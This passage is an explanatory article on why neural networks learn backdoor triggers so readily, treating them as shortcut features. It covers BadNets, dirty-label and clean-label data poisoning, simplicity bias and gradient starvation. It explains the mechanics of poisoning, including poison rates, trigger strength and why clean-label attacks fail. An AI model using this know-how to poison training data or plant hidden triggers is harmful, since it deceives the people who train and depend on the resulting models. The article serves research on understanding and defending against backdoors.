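# Backdoor Triggers as Shortcut Features: Simplicity Bias and What Makes a Trigger Easy to Learn

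## Backdoors, triggers and the shortcut explanation

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model handles ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. Attackers usually plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means tampering with a small part of the training data. A trigger can be a few bright pixels in a photograph, an odd word in a sentence or something much less conspicuous. Neural networks learn triggers readily, sometimes from fewer than two training examples in a thousand. One explanation is shortcut learning, the tendency of trained networks to rely on superficial cues that happen to predict the right answer. A trigger would then be an unusually good cue of this kind.

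The attack goes back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a user who pays an outside party to train a network and checks only its accuracy on held-out data. They took a standard set of handwritten digits, added copies with one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label, and trained a network on the mixture. Its error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and it gave digits with the pixel the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. A street-sign detector trained on poisoned pictures classified more than 90% of stop signs with a Post-it-sized sticker as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. In the digit classifier, they found first-layer filters that only detected the trigger. The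 sign detector had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present.

### One poisoned dataset from start to finish

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes (airplane, ship, dog and so on), with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker picks 500 training images at random, stamps a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of each, and labels them all "airplane". The patch covers nine of an image's 1,024 pixels. Each class makes up a tenth of the set, so about 50 of the 500 images already showed airplanes and the other 450 or so now have a false label. A victim who doesn't know about the changes then trains a network on the data in the usual way.

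The patch is the trigger and "airplane" is the target label. The poison rate, written π, is 1%, because 500 of the 50,000 training images carry the trigger. Some papers instead count poisoned images as a share of a single class, which would make the same 500 images 10% of a class of 5,000. Trigger strength, written α, is how much the trigger changes an input, which here means how sharply the patch stands out from the pixels it covers. An attacker can make up for a lower poison rate with a stronger trigger, or the reverse, and Seddik and Seddik (2026) derive how much of one offsets the other in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*

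Two numbers then describe the trained network. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on the 10,000 test images as they are, without the patch. For comparison, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences, trained four common architectures on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and got between 92.1% and 96.6%. A successful backdoor leaves the figure about where it was, so the victim's ordinary checks turn up nothing. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from stamping the patch on test images and counting how many the network now calls airplanes. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as

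ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the network, T the operation that adds the trigger, t the target label and y the true label of the image x. The condition y ≠ t excludes the 1,000 test images that really show airplanes. A perfectly innocent network would call most of those airplanes with or without a patch, and counting them would hand it an apparent success rate of nearly 10%.

The attacker needs fewer than the 500 images in the example. Turner and colleagues repeated the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10 and found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. Experiments are needed to determine whether the patch's size, contrast or position decides if the attack succeeds at such low rates.

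The poisoning described so far is dirty-label, meaning that the attacker relabels the stamped images to the target class. Anyone who looks at a frog labelled "airplane" will notice the error, and Turner and colleagues showed that inspecting a small part of the dataset can be enough to find such images. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, scored every image with a classifier trained on just 1,024 trustworthy examples, and inspected the 300 images that fitted their labels worst. About 20 of those were poisoned. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker avoids the problem by stamping only images that already belong to the target class and leaving every label correct. In the running example, the attacker would put the patch only on real airplanes.

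Clean-label poisoning hardly works when the attacker only stamps the trigger on the images. Turner and colleagues tried this on each of the ten classes, stamping up to a quarter of the class (1,250 images), and the ASR exceeded 50% for only one class. That is more than sixteen times the number of images that sufficed with false labels. Their clean-label attacks worked only after they also altered the stamped images to make the ordinary content harder to classify. Any explanation of why triggers are easy to learn must also account for the failure of the simpler attack.

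### A shortcut without an attacker

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. Most later work uses this definition. A shortcut and the intended rule can score equally well on test data from the same source as the training data, which makes them impossible to tell apart there, but only the intended rule still works on data from elsewhere.

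Shortcuts are well documented in language inference, where the task is to decide whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves the matter open. For two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote the hypotheses to fit a given label, and a person who has to contradict a sentence quickly tends to use a negation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong indicators of the label "contradiction". They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should make the task impossible. It got 67% of SNLI right, against 34% for always guessing the most common label. They also retested three then-leading models on the examples that this classifier had got wrong, and the scores dropped steeply; one model went from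 85.8% on the full SNLI test set to 71.3%. Some of those examples may be hard for other reasons, so the drop is an upper estimate of what the shortcuts contributed.

Nobody planted the negation words, but anyone who knows about them can use them as a trigger, because inserting "never" into a hypothesis moves the prediction towards contradiction. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, describe a similar weakness in vision models. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, towards the class "tennis ball". They also planted a trigger that looks natural by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats, after which a hat on another animal skewed the prediction towards "cat". They conclude that without assumptions about the data, it is impossible in principle to tell triggers from ordinary features.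 *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) attributes "natural backdoors" in models of program code to clean but biased training data, in which certain tokens happen to accompany certain labels.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that draws this distinction, lists data poisoning among the deliberate sources of spurious correlations. In these terms, the attacker with the patch creates the spurious correlation, and the model learns the shortcut through ordinary training.

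The patch differs from negation words in two ways. Negation words are common enough to raise a model's score on the benchmark, but the patch cannot affect the score because it never appears in the clean test images. It meets the definition of a shortcut only if the "same source" includes the attacker's contribution, so that 1% of the test images would carry the patch and the label "airplane". Unlike the patch, negation also has exceptions. In the version of MultiNLI that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples contain a negation word but are entailments.

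### The explanation in three claims

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a proposal for a defence, puts the explanation in a single sentence, with triggers in the same list as texture and colour among the simple features that networks learn before complex ones. The sentence packs together three claims, and each could be false while the others held:

1. Predictivity: where the trigger occurs in the training data, it indicates the target label almost perfectly.
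2. Availability: a network can extract the trigger from the input easily.
3. Preference: when several features would fit the training labels, training tends to produce a network that relies on the easy one and neglects the harder ones.

**Predictivity** is guaranteed in the running example because every training image with the patch has the label "airplane". It would fail if something much like the patch already occurred in clean images of other classes, so Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in every unmodified digit. To test whether predictivity matters, one could stamp the patch on further images and leave their true labels alone. If the ASR stayed high as these counterexamples accumulated, the reliability of the cue could not be what makes backdoors form. Models rely on negation words despite thousands of exceptions, so a cue can evidently do damage even when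 it is some way short of perfect.

The patch is a shortcut for only 500 of the 50,000 training images. The poisoned set contains about 5,450 images labelled "airplane", and only 9% of them carry the patch. A network therefore cannot lower its training loss much by learning the patch instead of what airplanes look like, and has to learn both.

**Availability.** If the patch is easy to extract, the loss on patched images should fall early in training, and a few such images should be enough for the model to learn the trigger. Slow learning of patched images, or an ASR that rose only after thousands of examples, would count against the claim. Wu and colleagues found that, for most combinations of attack, poison rate and trigger strength, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. The exception was the *BadNets* patch, the running example. The model learned those poisoned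 images more slowly than the clean ones, although the ASR still ended up high.

Wu and colleagues suspect data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips images during training and can cut off or displace a small patch. This fits a result from Turner and colleagues. In their clean-label attacks, a patch in one corner became essentially useless once they turned augmentation on, while a version with the patch in all four corners, which survives crops and flips, worked better than before. If augmentation is the reason, a trigger's availability depends on the training procedure as well as the trigger itself, and a patch that a person spots at once may be hard for a network to use.

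Learning speed is an imperfect measure of a trigger's simplicity. Wu and colleagues also found that, at least for a trigger blended over the whole picture, poisoned images produce gradients (the corrections that training applies to the network's weights) that are far more similar to one another than those of clean images. They attribute this to the poisoned images sharing one target label, while clean images have ten different labels. That would speed up learning even for a trigger that was not especially simple. Khaddaj and colleagues instead measure a feature's strength as the change in the model's output, on inputs with that feature, when the training set contains one more example of it. A strong feature needs few examples. To estimate the strength of a red square added to 1% of CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of the poisoned set. This measure is closer to what an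 attacker cares about, but it does not separate the trigger's availability from its predictivity or from the effects of the images' other features.

The shortcut explanation depends mostly on the claim of preference, that a network will learn the trigger over other general rules that fit the same images. The ordinary dirty-label attack provides less evidence for this claim than one might expect. If a ship has the patch and the label "airplane", its ordinary features still indicate "ship", so the network can fit the example only by using the patch or by memorising that picture. The network learns the patch instead of memorising some 450 separate exceptions, but no other general rule was available to fit the same images.

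Clean-label poisoning does set up such a competition. On a patched airplane, the wings and the patch both indicate the correct label, and the patch is simpler by any ordinary standard. Turner and colleagues found that the attack mostly fails. Their explanation is that when a network can already classify the image from its content, training does little to connect the patch with the label. This counts against the strongest form of preference, in which training always favours the simplest predictive feature. It doesn't rule out a weaker form, in which a network learns an easy feature when harder ones leave some of the training error unexplained. If the weaker form is right, triggers should become more effective as the rest of the image becomes harder to classify. An experiment in which degrading the ordinary features made no difference would refute it.

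The opposite mistake is to infer preference from reliance alone. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models sometimes adopt a spurious feature even when it is no easier to learn than the relevant ones, such as when the relevant features are noisier. A high ASR shows that the network uses the trigger, but not whether it does so because the trigger is simple.

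Other explanations of backdoors are that a large network has spare capacity for a trigger detector alongside its normal function, as the dedicated filters and neurons in *BadNets* suggest, or that it can memorise individual training examples, including those with false labels. Both are compatible with the shortcut explanation, since a network might have room for a detector and be able to memorise the poisoned images, but still learn the patch first because it is the easiest thing to learn.

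## Why networks prefer the simplest feature that predicts the label

Testing whether training favours simple features requires data in which a simple feature and a complex one both predict the label. Ordinary photographs are unsuitable because nobody knows exactly which features they contain or how reliable each one is. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses artificial datasets, and measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The simplest features need only one piece, a single threshold.

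### One line against many slabs

Each example in their main synthetic dataset is a list of 50 numbers with one of two labels. One number is the simple feature, which lies between 0.1 and 1 for one label and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a threshold at zero separates the labels. The other 49 are "slab" features. Each one's range is split into five separate stretches that alternate between the labels, so a classifier needs four thresholds to sort them. Any one of the 50 numbers predicts the label perfectly, but a network that combined them all would be harder to fool, because an attacker would have to change many of them at once.

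To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues scrambled features in the test examples. They replaced a feature's value with the value from another example picked at random, which keeps the feature's usual range but destroys its link to the label. They measured performance by AUC, which is 1.0 when a model ranks every positive example above every negative one and 0.5 when it ranks them no better than chance. Scrambling the simple feature lowered the AUC to 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features at once left it at 1.0 and barely changed the raw output scores. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and also for a wide fully connected network with 249 slab features and one simple one.

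The networks could learn the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy on the slab features alone.

They then made the simple feature unreliable. In 10% of the examples it fell into a narrow band around zero where it did not help predict the label, so a classifier that used only this feature could be right at most 95% of the time. The slab features, now with seven stretches each, still predicted the label perfectly. The networks reached between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data, and scrambling the unreliable feature reduced their accuracy to chance. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not help. The networks' accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is more than the unreliable feature allows, so they had presumably memorised many of the ambiguous examples.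 The slab features provided a general rule that covered those examples, but the rule was complex, so the networks memorised them instead. A network could also memorise the 450 or so falsely labelled images in the running CIFAR-10 example, and this result suggests that it will learn the trigger instead only if the trigger is simple enough.

For a test with real images, Shah and colleagues made collages with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck. Four standard image architectures, including ResNet50 and DenseNet121, classified the collages with 100% accuracy, and scrambling the photographs had no effect on any of them. Without the digits, GoogLeNet, one of the four, told the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy. Neither ensembles of several networks nor adversarial training, in which the training inputs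 include small changes meant to fool the model, led the networks to use the complex features.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of this. It reports that on the same collages, networks do pick up the photograph if one looks only at the top-ranked components of what they have learned. Both findings could be right, because the scrambling test measures a network's final output, and a network might represent a feature internally without using it to produce that output.

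### What the theorems assume and prove

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer. The data contain one linear feature with the value −1 or 1, one slab feature with the value −1, 0 or 1, and many columns of random noise, for *d* columns in total. The proof assumes small random starting weights, fixed output weights, a training set whose size grows at least as fast as *d*², and a number of large-batch training steps that doesn't grow with *d*. After those steps, the network classifies nearly all new examples correctly. Its weights on the linear feature are roughly √*d* times as large as its weights on the slab feature, which have hardly changed from their starting values.

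This happens because, in the first steps of training, the gradient from every example pushes the weight on the linear feature in the same direction, since the feature's sign matches the label. The slab feature is 0 for one label and either −1 or 1 for the other, and the pushes from −1 and 1 cancel if both are equally common. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) uses this contrast between steady and fluctuating gradients to explain why networks trained on texture images relied on a few low spatial frequencies (slow changes of brightness across the picture), although the high ones predicted the label better.

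Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the data in this theorem are extremely special. Their own theorem covers any dataset in which the features are independent of one another given the label, exactly one feature is linearly separable, and at least one other could predict the label by itself. It applies to an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer in the feature-learning regime, where the internal features adapt to the data. If training converges, the network depends only on the linearly separable feature. Nobody has extended the proof to deep networks, but Morwani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in classifiers of real photographs. They found that a small set of input directions almost completely determined the classifier's output. Swapping everything outside those directions between two images barely changed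 the output, yet a second network could learn the task well from what the first had not used.

### Several cues, all equally good

Slabs are an artificial kind of complexity. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary visual cues instead. Its images show simple shapes on a black background, which vary in colour, size, shape and orientation. In the training set these four cues always changed together, so one class might contain only small red ellipses at a certain angle, and a classifier could get every training image right by using any one cue. The test images mixed the cues. If a network trained on small red ellipses and large blue squares sees a small blue square, you can tell from its answer whether it uses size or the other two cues, colour and shape.

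Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, each ten times from different random weights. All three architectures relied on colour almost every time. In the fully connected network and the transformer, accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance with three classes. The ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When they removed colour from the predictive cues, size took its place. With photographs of faces, the networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age.

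Scimeca and colleagues explain the order in which the ResNet adopted the cues by the complexity of each cue. As a rough measure of complexity, they looked for the smallest version of the ResNet that could fit the labels for one cue with under 1% training error. Colour required about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation required more than 273,000, and none of the networks they tried fitted it fully. This ranking matches the order of adoption.

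Their argument for why complexity should matter is about volume. Imagine every possible setting of a network's weights as a point in a very large space. Many of these points fit the ambiguous training data, some by using colour and others by using orientation. If the colour solutions take up far more of the space, training from a random starting point is more likely to end at one of them. The supporting theory, from earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, gives an upper limit on the probability *p(f)* that random weights produce a function *f*:

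p(f) ≲ 2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where *K(f)* is the length of the shortest description of *f*, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on *f*. The limit falls exponentially as functions become more complex.

To check this, Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to rely on each cue, then perturbed their weights and trained them again on the ambiguous data. Networks that relied on colour continued to do so even after large perturbations, while the others drifted towards colour. They also connected a colour network to an orientation network by a path through weight space along which the training loss stayed near zero. Networks on this path relied on colour until close to the orientation end.

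These tests sample only the neighbourhoods of a few trained networks, and the theoretical limit concerns random weights rather than trained ones. The complexity measure is also somewhat circular, because the size of the smallest network that training can fit to a cue partly reflects how easily networks learn that cue, which the measure was supposed to explain. Ranking the cues by neighbourhood size doesn't quite match the order of preference, because it puts the shape cue ahead of the size cue. The evidence for the order in which networks adopt the cues is solid, and the volume argument is a plausible explanation for that order.

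### When an available feature beats a more reliable one

In real data, a shortcut usually predicts the label less well than the feature the task is about. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied a feature's predictivity and availability independently.

Their data start from two hidden numbers, one for the "shortcut" feature and one for the "core" feature. The sign of each number agrees with the label with a set probability, called the feature's predictivity. The experimenter then embeds each number along a random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and can control a feature's availability at this step in two ways. Amplification multiplies the feature's contribution to the input. Nesting passes the feature through several random nonlinear layers that the network must in effect undo.

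Some use of the shortcut is correct, since it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier for the same data and counted only the excess reliance on the shortcut as bias. They held the core feature's predictivity at 90%. When the shortcut was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, for example at 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear models had little bias, but a single hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function was enough to produce one.

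They found the same with images. They trained a ResNet to classify pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network relied more on the circle, even when the square was the better predictor. They also used Waterbirds, a set of photographs that places land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The more reliably the background predicted the label in training, the worse the network did on birds with the wrong background, and its accuracy fell much more steeply than the best classifier's. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network rely more on the bird.

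Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for when availability outweighs predictivity. It applies to very wide two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where the internal features stay almost fixed during training. The rule uses a feature's amplification, *a*, and the distance of its average value from zero in units of its spread, μ. More predictive features have a larger μ. A network with the ReLU activation, which passes positive values on and sets negative ones to zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product *a*·μ. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network would therefore be more sensitive to the 85% feature once its amplification was more than about 1.24 times that of the 90% feature. A feature that is right only 60% of the time would need about five times the amplification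 of the 90% feature.

These thresholds give only the direction of the bias. The derivation approximates the ReLU calculation and assumes tight clusters of data. The effect first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so it must be tiny near the threshold. The derivation gives no bias for linear networks. The rule is still useful for thinking about triggers because it multiplies strength by reliability, and an attacker can raise either.

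### Four meanings of "simple"

"Simple" has had several meanings so far. For Shah and colleagues, a feature is simple if a straight boundary can separate the classes with it, and the low-dimensional projections of Morwani and colleagues are a related idea. For Scimeca and colleagues, a feature is simple if it has a short description. Hermann and colleagues mostly vary the size of a feature on the input, through either its strength or the number of pixels it covers. They call this availability, but other researchers would call a large feature easy.

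The fourth meaning is low mapping frequency, meaning that the network's output changes slowly as the input changes. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, estimate something close to mapping frequency by adding up how much the output changes along a straight line from one training example to another. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) also proposes a frequency-based measure, arguing that older measures only work on carefully controlled datasets.

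These meanings can conflict. For example, a dataset might contain greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and two labels, A and B. One corner pixel is 0.1 for label A and 0 for label B. Within each image, the other 1,023 pixels share one background shade, which is mid-grey (0.5) for label A and either black (0) or white (1) for label B. Each feature alone predicts the label perfectly.

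| Meaning of "simple" | Corner pixel | Background shade | Simpler feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | One threshold | Two thresholds | Corner pixel |
| Description length | One position (10 bits) and one threshold | Two thresholds, any position | Roughly a tie |
| Size on the input | One pixel, changed by 0.1 | 1,023 pixels, each changed by 0.5 | Background shade |
| Low mapping frequency | Output must switch over a distance of 0.1 | Output must switch over a distance of about 16 | Background shade |

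The tie on description length depends on what the learner can express concisely, such as a position or a threshold. So we can't use "networks learn the simplest feature" to make a prediction here without specifying which meaning of "simplest" applies. The 3-by-3 patch in the running example is also simple in some senses but not others. A few weights can detect it and a short sentence can describe it, but it covers under 1% of the image, so a very small change to the input has to flip the output.

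In an experiment close to this example, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026, *To Use or not to Use Muon*) trained a convolutional network on handwritten digits and lit one extra pixel in every image, at a position that depended on the digit. A linear classifier could read the label straight from the pixel. But when the pixel and the digit pointed to different labels, a network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) more often predicted the digit's label. It relied more often on the feature that was larger on the input than on the one that was simplest in the linear sense.

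### Optimiser, architecture or activation function

Shah and colleagues describe simplicity bias as a tendency of SGD and its variants. The clearest theoretical support comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. Dragutinović and colleagues summarise the known result that gradient descent learns the components of such a problem one at a time, strongest first, in time inversely proportional to each component's strength. They compare this with Muon, a newer optimiser that rescales each update to be equally strong in every direction it uses. A simplified version of Muon learns all the components at once and at the same speed.

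In the experiment with the extra pixel, this difference changed which feature the network relied on. Trained on the same data, the Muon network relied mostly on the pixel and the SGD network mostly on the digit. Making the pixel brighter reversed the advantage. SGD tends to learn the strongest feature first, which was now the pixel, so the networks trained with Muon recognised plain digits better. Muon is also used in practice, including by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports another dependence on the optimiser. Networks learned simpler mappings faster in most of its settings, but the order reversed for a ResNet trained on images with Adam, the most common alternative to SGD.

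Other evidence suggests that SGD is not essential to simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) reviews experiments in which training on the whole dataset at every step, or with methods that use no gradients, matched the test accuracy of SGD. Test accuracy is only indirect evidence about which features a network uses. The paper also cites more relevant work by Teney and others, in which networks with random, untrained weights computed mostly simple functions when they used activations like ReLU. If the bias exists before training, the optimiser cannot be its only source.

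In 2025, Teney and colleagues tested the role of the activation function. They represented it as a curve through about 50 adjustable points, repeatedly altered the curve, trained a new network with each version, and kept the changes that improved results on held-out data. They used ten-class collages of MNIST digits and CIFAR photographs, in which both halves predicted the label during training. A network with ReLU used only the digits, and its accuracy on the photographs was 10%, which is chance. With the same training collages, one learned activation function shifted the network towards the photographs, and another shifted it towards the digits.

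The result has two limits. The held-out data for the first function contained collages in which only the photograph matched the label, so the search for that function had information that ordinary training lacks. After enough training steps, the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits, and even before that their accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs. Teney and colleagues conclude that the bias depends on how well the architecture fits the data and isn't an unavoidable effect of SGD. The return to the digits shows that training also contributes to the bias.

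The evidence suggests that simplicity bias has several sources. A network's architecture, especially its activation function, affects which functions it can easily represent, and the optimiser affects the order in which it learns them. Activation functions are probably not the only part of the architecture that matters, since *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) finds that other design choices also have an effect. A backdoor trigger is therefore simple only relative to a particular network and training method. A patch that a convolutional network trained with SGD learns quickly could be harder or easier for a different network to learn.

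### A simple feature in one example out of a hundred

Shah and colleagues mention that backdoor attacks exploit the tendency of networks to learn superficial features. They did not test a backdoor attack, and neither did Scimeca and colleagues or Hermann and colleagues. In all three groups' datasets, every example contains the simple feature, whereas in the poisoned dataset of the running example, only 500 of 50,000 images contain the patch.

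A network can ignore the photographs in a collage because the digit predicts every label. A backdoor patch appears in so few images that the network has to learn the ordinary features as well, which rules out the extreme form of simplicity bias, where a network uses only the simplest feature. The remaining question is whether the network will add a rule for the patch to its ordinary classifier.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about this. They treat training as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a model *p* is

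L(p) + N · D(p),

where *L(p)* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D(p)* is the average number of bits per label that the model wastes by predicting imperfectly. The first cost is paid once and the second for every example. With little data a short, crude rule is cheapest, and with more data a longer and more accurate one pays for itself. They tested this with digits that had a coloured tint and a small watermark in the last column of pixels. The watermark was very informative, but it came from a bank of random patterns that a network would have to memorise, so the theory predicts that networks will start to use it only when there is enough data. Marty and colleagues report that the features their networks used changed with the amount of data as the theory predicts.

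By the same accounting, the patch rule takes roughly 230 bits to describe. Its nine pixels, with three 8-bit colour values each, take 216, and the patch's position and the target label take the rest. Suppose that a classifier without the rule gives a frog a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an airplane. It then needs about 10 bits to encode each frog's false label, or about 4,500 for the 450 or so falsely labelled images. The rule would save as many bits as it takes to describe after about 23 such images, which makes it less surprising that Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 poisoned images. The rule would save almost nothing on images with correct labels. A network doesn't store rules as strings of bits, so this only illustrates how a rare feature can be worth learning if the few examples that contain it are hard to explain otherwise.

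In deep linear networks, a feature that occurs in 1% of the examples has roughly a hundredth of the strength it would have if it occurred in all of them, so gradient descent should learn it late. But Wu and colleagues found that networks learned most kinds of poisoned images early. Either the triggers were strong enough to make up for their rarity, or the false labels sped up the learning.

Shah and colleagues' dataset with the unreliable feature is their closest to a poisoned dataset. In it, 10% of the examples lacked a usable simple feature, and the networks memorised many of them. At a 1% poison rate, 99% of the examples lack the trigger, and none of the three studies covers the range between 10% and 99%.

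## How the trigger competes with the ordinary features of an input

Whether a network learns a rare patch in addition to the ordinary features depends on how much training error those features leave.

### Ten exceptions or one pattern

Take 1,000 training images, 100 of airplanes and 900 of other things, and a classifier that only has to decide whether the label is "airplane". The attacker stamps the patch on ten of the 900 and labels them "airplane", so 1% of the whole set carries the trigger. To keep the arithmetic short, let one number *x* stand for all the ordinary content of an image, with the value +1 if the image shows an airplane and −1 if it doesn't. Let *t* be 1 if the image has the patch and 0 otherwise. The classifier computes

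score = a·x + b·t,

and gives "airplane" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Both weights, *a* and *b*, start at zero.

With cross-entropy, the usual loss function for classifiers, each image's influence on the weight update scales with one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the image's label. This factor is 0.01 for an image whose label already has a probability of 99%, and close to 1 for an image that the classifier gets badly wrong.

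Suppose first that the classifier cannot detect the patch. The 990 unaltered images push *a* up, and the ten triggered images push it down because their content doesn't match their labels. The two effects balance when the classifier gives a probability of 99% to whatever label the content indicates, since 990 × 0.01 and 10 × 0.99 both equal 9.9. At that point, the ten triggered images account for about 82% of the remaining loss.

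If the classifier can detect the patch, the ten images also push *b* up with their combined force of 9.9. No other image contains the patch, so nothing pushes *b* down. Because the trigger is rare, *b* grows more slowly, but it eventually outweighs *a*, and from then on the classifier also labels a new picture of a frog with the patch "airplane".

A real network could memorise the ten pictures instead. We can represent this by adding ten weights to the classifier, each of which responds to only one of the triggered pictures. The push on each of these weights is 0.99, against 9.9 for *b*, so *b* grows ten times as fast and supplies ten elevenths of the correction. Once the ten pictures have the right score, the push on all eleven weights fades and memorising stops. This assumes that the patch is as large on the input as the details that distinguish one picture from another. In a real photograph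 those details fill the frame and the patch covers nine pixels, so memorising competes more strongly with a small or faint trigger than it does in this example.

### The same ten images with correct labels

In the clean-label version, the attacker puts the patch on ten of the 100 airplanes and leaves every label unchanged. The content of these images already indicates the right label. When the classifier gives that label a probability of 99% on each of the ten images, their combined force on *b* is only 0.1, about a hundredth of the force in the dirty-label version.

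The patch does no better early in training, when every image still contributes a large gradient. All 1,000 images change *a* in the same direction, but only ten change *b*, and none of those ten ever contributes a larger gradient than an airplane without the patch, so *b* can never exceed 1% of *a*. If an attacker later stamps the patch on a frog, the score rises from −*a* to at most −0.99*a*, and the classifier still labels the image "not an airplane".

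In dirty-label poisoning, the network trains on images whose content indicates one class and whose patch indicates another, and it has to follow the patch to reduce the loss. The attacker needs the network to do the same at test time. Clean-label images never contain that conflict, so training on them doesn't teach the network to favor the patch over contrary content.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the effect in which frequent features slow the learning of rare ones by using up the gradient. It analyzes a class in which one feature occurs in every example and another in only a fraction of them. An airplane class with a clean-label trigger has this structure.

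Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory further for networks in the lazy regime, which behave like linear models built on a fixed set of internal features. They split those features into independent directions. Each direction *i* has a strength *sᵢ* in the training data, and the trained network has a response *zᵢ* to it. By their definition, feature *i* starves feature *j* if

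dzⱼ / d(sᵢ²) < 0,

which means that making feature *i* stronger reduces the trained network's response to feature *j*. They prove that a stronger feature starves a weaker one in a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, provided that the two features overlap slightly in the training examples. The choice of loss matters, because in a lazy network trained with squared error, each direction learns independently of the others. The proof relies on a small overlap and an approximate solution, so it only suggests what happens in networks that learn their own features.

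They also demonstrated the effect on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they shifted the points slightly, so that the horizontal coordinate alone separated the classes by a narrow margin, the network ignored the vertical coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

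Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that removes the starvation. The network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with a quarter of the labels wrong. The colour of a digit matched its label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in testing. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large outputs, which their theory predicts will let each feature develop independently. The score rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on greyscale digits. The new network had still learned the colour, and it did as badly as the ordinary one when shown colour without a digit, but it had also learned the shapes. Because they tuned the penalty on the test images, the result shows that starvation can be undone, but not how well the method would work without access to those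 images.

In the coloured digits, the shortcut is in every image, and learning it leaves little gradient for learning the shapes. Clean-label poisoning puts the shortcut in only a few images, and the network learns the ordinary features first, which leaves little gradient for learning the shortcut. In the dirty-label example, the patch takes the gradient away from the ten weights that would have memorised the pictures. Pezeshki and colleagues didn't study backdoors, but their mechanism, gradient starvation, accounts for all three cases.

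### Making the ordinary features harder to use

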